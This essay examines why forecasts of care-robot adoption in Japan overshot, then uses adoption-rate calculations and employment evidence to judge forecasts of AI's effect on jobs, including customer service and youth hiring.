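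Forecasters also underestimated progress in the software behind chatbots. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters had an incentive to be accurate and nothing to sell, but their median forecast was 12.7% correct answers, and the best system reached 50.3%. They were predicting capability, however, and a higher score does not by itself change how many people a call centre employs.

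Official job forecasts have been too low for some occupations and too high for others. In its projections for 2010–2020, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of home health and personal care aides to grow from 1.9 million to 3.2 million. The number reached about 3.5 million by 2020, although changes in how the bureau counts these workers may explain part of the difference. The bureau also expected the number of shop assistants to grow to almost 5 million by 2020, but there were only about 4.3 million in 2019, before the pandemic closed shops.

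### Robotaxis arrived late

Driverless taxis show how a forecast can look like a complete failure and then partly come true. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. In 2021 almost all ride-hailing customers still had a human driver, and a sceptic could have cited robotaxis as a perfect example of hype.

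Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Zimmer and Musk got their dates wrong, but the technology had not failed.

The number of rides is still small compared with what Zimmer and Musk expected. Uber handled about 3.5 billion trips worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 270 million a week. Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would be about 0.15% of that. Robotaxis work in ordinary traffic and customers pay to ride in them, so they have got past the steps at which most care robots failed, but they have not yet replaced a large share of drivers.

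### From a shortage of workers to a forecast of robots

Successful forecasts mostly rested on something that already worked or a trend already under way. Many forecasts about care robots are based on need instead. For example, forecasters expect Japan to use machines because it will need them as its elderly population grows and its workforce shrinks. But need doesn't guarantee use, because a shortage of workers makes a good machine more valuable without making machines safe, useful or cheap.

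In the 1992 Delphi survey, experts expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. The need was urgent, and governments and companies spent heavily on research, but scientists could not make a vaccine that worked. Yokoo lists the reason as technical difficulty.

The same reasoning recurs in writing about robots. Komatsu thought Japan's rapid ageing made future demand for life-support robots certain. The Japan Science and Technology Agency cites an official forecast that sales of service robots would grow from 1 trillion yen in 2020 to nearly 5 trillion in 2035, and attributes the growth partly to the shrinking workforce. Worldwide sales in 2019 were about 1.8 trillion yen on the federation's original figures, so Japan would have needed more than half of the world market to reach 1 trillion yen in 2020. Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness for home-care use* mentions the projected shortage of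 570,000 care workers right next to the expectation that robots will play an important role.

Some Japanese researchers have questioned this reasoning. The machine-industry institute's 2021 report began by treating the need for service robots in an ageing society as beyond dispute. Later in the report, the institute's committee argued that developers should stop assuming care homes needed robots, because so few homes were using them after years of support. Mori (2020), in *ロボット産業を取り巻く近況*, thought that expectations had partly run ahead of the technology because people hoped robots would solve the country's labour shortage. She also noted that robots were in the news almost every week, although many of the businesses closed within a few years. Launches make better news than closures, so people who follow the news will overestimate how many robots are in use.

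### How promises help to raise money

Researchers who study expectations in technology argue that forecasts attract money, staff and allies, and that once enough people accept a forecast, they plan as if it were true. The Japan Times (2009) reported that a government panel said care robots would be in Japanese households within five years. Based on that projection, officials and companies were to speed up work on safety standards, which the officials considered essential for creating a market.

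The international safety standard for such robots appeared in 2014, when the forecast's five years ended, but care robots had not become a normal part of Japanese homes. The forecast was wrong in any useful sense, although a few test households would have satisfied its wording. It may still have helped to organise work on safety.

Wagner (2016) found that some Japanese government strategy papers included science fiction stories about families and older people living with robots. A story can make a policy easier to imagine, but it leaves out prices, breakdowns and the time carers spend charging the robot. Wagner concluded that discussion of robot-assisted living in Japan still contained more fiction than science.

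Neven and Peine (2017), in *From Triple Win to Triple Sin*, examined a similar promise in European policy, that technology for older people would improve their lives, reduce the cost of care and create business for companies. They argue that this promise is hard to criticise because a critic appears to oppose all three benefits. They also argue that it encourages designers to see older people mainly as frail and in need of help, and so to make products that many older people do not want. Their argument concerns how people talk and design and does not measure forecasts, but it helps explain why a promise can survive repeated disappointments.

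### Bias and motive

Forecasters are biased if their errors go in one direction much more often than the other, even if they are honest. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) gives a well-measured example from transport. Passenger forecasts were wrong by more than 40% for 72% of rail projects, while traffic forecasts were that far off for only 25% of road projects. More importantly, rail projects attracted on average only about half the expected passengers, while roads carried slightly more traffic than expected. If the difficulty of forecasting were the only cause, rail forecasts would probably have been too low about as often as too high.

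Experts can show a similar bias about their own field. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) found that self-rated top experts in an Austrian Delphi survey were more optimistic than people who knew less about the topic. These experts were closely involved in the technology and tended to underestimate the problems of putting it to use. Tichy therefore preferred large surveys to small panels of specialists. A second round of questions may also make people more cautious. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba report that experts in Japan's tenth survey postponed the expected date by two or three years for about a fifth of the topics after seeing other people's answers.

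Long-range forecasts and sales targets for care robots in Japan were nearly all too high, which suggests bias. But they came from a small circle of ministries, agencies and trade bodies that read each other's reports. Four forecasts based on the same assumption about ageing are closer to one mistake than to four, so these misses are weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent misses would be.

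The motives are harder to establish. A ministry that wants companies to invest has a reason to announce a large future market. In a 2019 overview of its care-robot programme, METI acknowledged that companies were reluctant to develop such robots partly because they saw no market for them. It had budgeted 11.1 billion yen over five years to overcome this and other obstacles. Large forecasts are also more useful to manufacturers, which want customers and investors, and to market-research firms, which sell reports to companies hoping to enter a growing business.

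Engineers are optimistic for a different reason. They see a machine succeed in the laboratory and know how they would fix its remaining faults, but they may know little about how a care home schedules its staff. The Japanese roboticist Hirohiko Arai observed in *学術的ロボット研究の問題点について* that most results of robot research are never put to effective practical use. He argued that academics rarely treated this as a problem because they could count the research as a success anyway. A researcher can therefore build a career on demonstrations without finding out why nobody bought the machine.

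A motive alone does not show that a forecast is wrong. The Japan Robot Association and the International Federation of Robotics both represent the industry and benefit from optimism. The association's forecast for 2010 was far too high, while the federation slightly underestimated growth over three years. The federation's shorter horizon is a better explanation for the difference than greater honesty. Proving deliberate exaggeration would require evidence such as an internal sales forecast well below the published one.

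## What do these errors imply for forecasts of AI's effect on jobs?

Many people who forecast the spread of care robots started from what a machine could do or how badly a country needed it. They would have done better to start from what had happened to similar machines, then estimate purchases, use and staff savings separately. Forecasters can use the same method for AI, although researchers disagree about how far the history of robots applies to software.

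### Starting from similar cases

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes are the starting point for a new forecast. Flyvbjerg, who studied the errors in rail and road forecasts, recommends that planners find comparable projects, see how their results varied, and only then ask how the new project differs. Since rail lines in his data attracted about half the expected passengers, a planner who expects 10 million on a new line should start from 5 million and go higher only with good evidence.

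Employers' expectations of AI can be adjusted in the same way. In 2025, 32% of the people McKinsey surveyed expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. In 2026, 39% expected a reduction over the coming year. If they are overestimating by the same proportion, about 17% will report one in 2027. That is a more sensible starting point than 39%, though it is based on only one earlier comparison, and better AI could bring reductions up to the level employers expect.

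A forecast can change a great deal depending on which existing technology it uses for comparison. At their recent pace, transfer aids would reach another 10% of Japanese residential and overnight services in five years, while bed sensors would reach another 30%. A new lifting robot does the same job as a transfer aid but might work much better, so a forecaster could use 10% and 30% as the ends of a range for its adoption.

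### A lifting robot in Japanese care homes

Suppose a company starts selling a robot in 2030 that can move most adults from bed to wheelchair. To estimate how much it would reduce the labour employed in Japanese residential care by 2035, multiply five figures:

reduction = t × a × u × s × p

Here t is the share of working time that the task takes, a is the share of homes that have the robot, and u is the share of lifts for which those homes use it. The variable s is the share of staff time the robot saves on each of those lifts, and p is the share of the saved hours that managers turn into fewer posts.

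| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent lifting and moving residents (t) | 9% | 9% | 9% | Time records from 12 homes in 2025 |
| Homes with the robot (a) | 10% | 20% | 30% | Five years at the pace of transfer aids or sensors |
| Lifts done with it (u) | 25% | 50% | 90% | A guess; almost a fifth of buyers gave up transfer aids |
| Time saved per lift (s) | 10% | 40% | 80% | Earlier machines ranged from losing time to halving it |
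| Saved hours that become fewer posts (p) | 5% | 20% | 50% | A guess; 3.3% of sensor users cut night staff |
| **Reduction in labour** | **0.001%** | **0.07%** | **1.0%** | |

The central estimate is a loss of about 700 posts per million care workers. Even the high estimate is small, because lifting takes up so little of a shift, and homes that are short of staff might not employ fewer people at all.

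The outer columns are too extreme to use as a range, because the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by so much. If each assumption's range has an 80% chance of containing the true figure, and the errors are independent, the reduction has roughly an 80% chance of being between 0.01% and 0.3%.

### AI in customer service

The same formula can estimate how much less labour a desk-based job, such as customer service in a rich country, will use in 2029 than it would have used without generative AI. Here u is the share of enquiries that software handles, and s is the share of agents' time this saves after they have dealt with its mistakes.

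Generative AI starts from a much higher level of adoption than care robots. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees were using it in spring 2026, although some were only experimenting.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent answering customers (t) | 70% | 70% | 70% | A guess; the rest is training, breaks and administration |
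| Employers using AI for it (a) | 60% | 80% | 95% | French firms' use of AI for any purpose |
| Enquiries that software handles (u) | 10% | 25% | 50% | Gartner forecast 10% by 2026; Klarna reported two-thirds of chats |
| Time saved on those enquiries (s) | 60% | 75% | 90% | A guess; some customers ring back |
| Saved hours that become fewer posts (p) | 20% | 50% | 90% | In 2025, a fifth of managers had cut agents because of AI |
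| **Reduction in labour** | **0.5%** | **5%** | **27%** | |

With independent errors, the 80% range is roughly 1.5% to 14%.

The central estimate of 5% looks too low, given that the number of American customer service representatives already fell by 9.2% in the two years to May 2025. Some of that fall had other causes, such as offshoring, but the calculation also leaves out AI that helps agents with the enquiries they still handle. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study, such help cut the time per problem by 13%. If the same saving applies to the remaining three-quarters of enquiries and the other assumptions stay the same, labour falls by almost another 3%, for a total of about 8%.

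A forecast of employment also needs an assumption about demand. If each enquiry took 8% less labour, and the cheaper service led customers to make 10% more enquiries, employment would rise by about 1%.

### How multiplying can make a forecast too low

Each extra step in these calculations shrinks the answer, so anyone who wants a smaller number can add more steps. To avoid this, forecasters have to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. If the share of lifts done with a robot already allows for staff who find the robot slow, reducing it further for poor training would count the same problem twice.

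The factors also tend to rise and fall together. A robot that lifts people quickly and gently will sell better, staff will use it more often, and it will save more time. Suppose each of four factors is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Each averages 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives 6%. But if all four are always high or low together, their product averages 21%.

An unlikely breakthrough can raise the average further. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company's robot can do tasks that fill half the shift, not just the lifting. Labour would then fall by 3.8% if a fifth of homes had the robot, used it for 90% of those tasks, saved 60% of the time and turned 70% of the savings into fewer posts. The average over both possibilities is about 0.4%, six times the central estimate for the lifting robot, but the most likely outcome is still close to zero. A planner deciding how many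 carers to train should see both the average and the most likely outcome, because someone who saw only one could overlook either the likely small effect or the possible serious one.

### Is AI a normal technology?

These calculations use past adoption as a guide to the future. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for doing so with AI. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

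"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. A company can release a much better model in a day, but a law firm still has to decide which work to trust it with and who will check the results. In slides on the argument, Narayanan adds that we can't tell from testing a model whether products built on it are useful.

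The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects an even slower process. He argues that technologies that reshaped the economy, such as domestic electricity and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so. But a technology can reduce jobs in one occupation long before it reshapes the whole economy, as AI is probably doing in call centres.

Company surveys are consistent with slow diffusion. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but the share who said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit had hardly changed in a year. Fortune (2026) put that share at 37% of the 1,719 people surveyed, although nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI. Genre and Parpais found that only 31% of French firms using generative AI had seen productivity gains, or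 about a fifth of all firms surveyed.

The profit figure is weaker evidence about jobs than it seems. The share of companies that benefit can stay the same while the benefits at those companies grow. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, which would keep profits flat even if AI replaced many workers.

### Why software could spread faster than robots

A care home has to wait for a factory to build its robot, but an office can use a new language model on the day of its release with the computers it already has. The same model can also answer a customer, update the account and write up the complaint, so the time it saves is more likely to add up to a whole job.

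AI can also do some of the integration work, such as writing the code that connects it to a company's records, drafting new instructions for staff and testing the results. People had to do nearly all of this work with earlier technologies, which is a large part of why adoption was slow. If AI takes over this work, integration costs will fall as the AI improves.

AI is improving faster than many experts expected. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1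 hours.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much larger advances soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now think AI able to replace the best human researchers in the field will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

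The group's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, overestimated early progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But in August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group now estimates for November.

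*AI 2027* and the group's new forecasts are mainly about what AI will be able to do. Even if AI could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, employers would still have to buy it, come to rely on it and decide to cut jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply to predictions of rapid change is, as a summary on daily.dev puts it, that instant access to AI does not mean rapid integration. An insurer can open a chatbot in seconds and still spend a year deciding whether to let it approve claims.

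The best counterargument is that AI able to do a whole job may need little integration. A company could give it an email account, a manual and access to the customer database, as it would a new employee working from home. Call centres are especially open to this because many already send work to outside suppliers. Those that do have written down their procedures, set up remote access and learned to check the quality of work done elsewhere, so they have already done much of the preparation for handing the work to software.

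Someone still has to build a machine that can safely hold a frail person, so the record of care robots is a good starting point for forecasts about physical care, at least until a general-purpose robot works ordinary shifts. For desk work, the record of earlier office software is a reasonable guide to the next year or two, but forecasters should also give a separate estimate for AI that can do whole jobs.

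### What has happened to jobs so far

Overall employment still looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but young people are finding it harder to get some jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no evidence of widespread job losses in payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026.

They then sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% from November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. The most exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if their employment had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

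Although the gap is large for the people affected, it is small for the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in exposed occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those in exposed occupations is only about 1% of all the jobs in the sample.

Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. That pattern makes AI a more likely cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved it.

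Education could explain part of the gap. Young people's employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, but by only 9 after the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. The job market for graduates may have been weak for other reasons, or AI may be affecting the jobs that graduates do. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT appeared, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

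Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France. Their *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

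The Canadian evidence is less clear. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), from Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. A newer study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, which also occurred in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

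The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had a harder time getting jobs highly exposed to AI, while workers already in those jobs are no more likely to lose or leave them. It measured this change from 2019, so some of it may predate generative AI.

Danish records allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. Humlum and Vestergaard found a decline in early-career jobs similar to the American one, but it was not strongly linked to firms' use of generative AI (reported in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). If AI were the direct cause, the decline should be larger at the firms that use it. However, a firm without AI could also stop hiring because it expects to use AI soon or because competitors with AI have taken its customers, and a comparison between firms would miss both effects.

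A forecaster who counts only redundancies would therefore miss most of the change so far. Forecasters need to specify whether they are predicting hiring, redundancies or total employment, and for which age group.

### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to replace skilled workers much later than the AI Futures Project does. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as a person.

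The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The experts' overall chance for 2050 is therefore closer to 40% than 50%. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median date of 2047.

The survey ended six months before the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, so panel members could not take the new estimate of faster progress into account. Their definition is also demanding, since failure in a single occupation would delay the date. But it is too lenient about cost to serve as a forecast of job losses, because a system that cost four times as much as a worker would qualify, and few employers would replace a worker with it.

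Karger and colleagues asked economists and others separate questions about what AI will be able to do and how that will affect the economy. In their "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses all customer service agents while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can assist in any home. If this happened, economists expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62%. Experts attributed about half of the fall to AI, or around 10 million jobs, and much of the rest to an ageing population.

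| Scenario for AI by 2030 | Economists' median forecast of labour force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Slow progress | 59.2% |
| Moderate progress | 57.0% |
| Rapid progress | 55.0% |

The median forecasts for slow and rapid progress differ by only about 4 percentage points. But within the rapid scenario, the 10th and 90th percentile forecasts are 45.5% and 61.0%, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Economists who agree about the technology can therefore still disagree by about 15 points about jobs. Better tests of AI models would do little to settle that disagreement, which is mainly about the steps that follow technical progress.

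Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, but he did not forecast that it would.

### Robot forecasts to check

Companies and researchers have made new promises about humanoid robots, and several are due within a few years. In October 2025 the Norwegian-American company 1X opened orders for Neo, a $20,000 home robot, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. The company said its staff could control the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would be selling its humanoid, Optimus, to the public by the end of 2027.

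Other forecasts cover prices or general use. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, 112 people together gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. *The $15 billion bet* (Buntz, 2025) quotes a prediction that many homes will have a humanoid, "but probably not until 2030". An expert quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *Robots will play a growing role in elder care, experts say* thinks competent humanoid carers are ten to fifteen years from being safe, reliable and affordable enough for homes.

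| Statement | Kind | Due | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X will deliver Neo to homes | Company plan | End of 2026 | Paying households with one, and the share of chores done without a remote operator |
| Tesla will sell Optimus to the public | Forecast | End of 2027 | Robots delivered to buyers outside Tesla |
| A robot that learns from video will cost under $20,000 | Forecast (74%) | Before 2030 | The price of a robot that customers can buy and teach this way |
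| Many homes will have a humanoid | Forecast | About 2030 | The share of households, once someone defines "many" |
| AIREC's programme will produce a robot that can change a nappy | Target | 2030 | Complete changes on people of normal weight, with every human intervention counted |
| Humanoid carers will be ready for homes | Forecast | Second half of the 2030s | Injury rates, price and hours of care done without help |
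| General-purpose robots will work alongside people in care | Target | 2050 | The share of care homes using one every day for several tasks |

METI's earlier programmes fell well short of their targets for new products, and that record is a useful starting point for judging the 2030 nappy target. The earlier targets were for products that care homes could buy or use, whereas a single successful nappy change in a laboratory might meet the new one, so it is more likely to be met than the record suggests. A robot that care homes can use to change nappies by 2030 is much less likely.

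Even at a low price, these robots might not replace labour. At 150 yen to the dollar, a $20,000 robot costs 3 million yen, or 600,000 yen a year over five years. If staff time costs 2,000 yen an hour and the robot has no running costs, it would pay for itself by saving a care home about 50 minutes of paid work a day. If care homes buy few robots at that price, the robots probably can't save even that much time.

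Sceptics also need to forecast investment separately from adoption. The annual State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find customers, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. The report may still be right that the robots are hard to put to use, but it wrongly assumed that investors would wait for customers.
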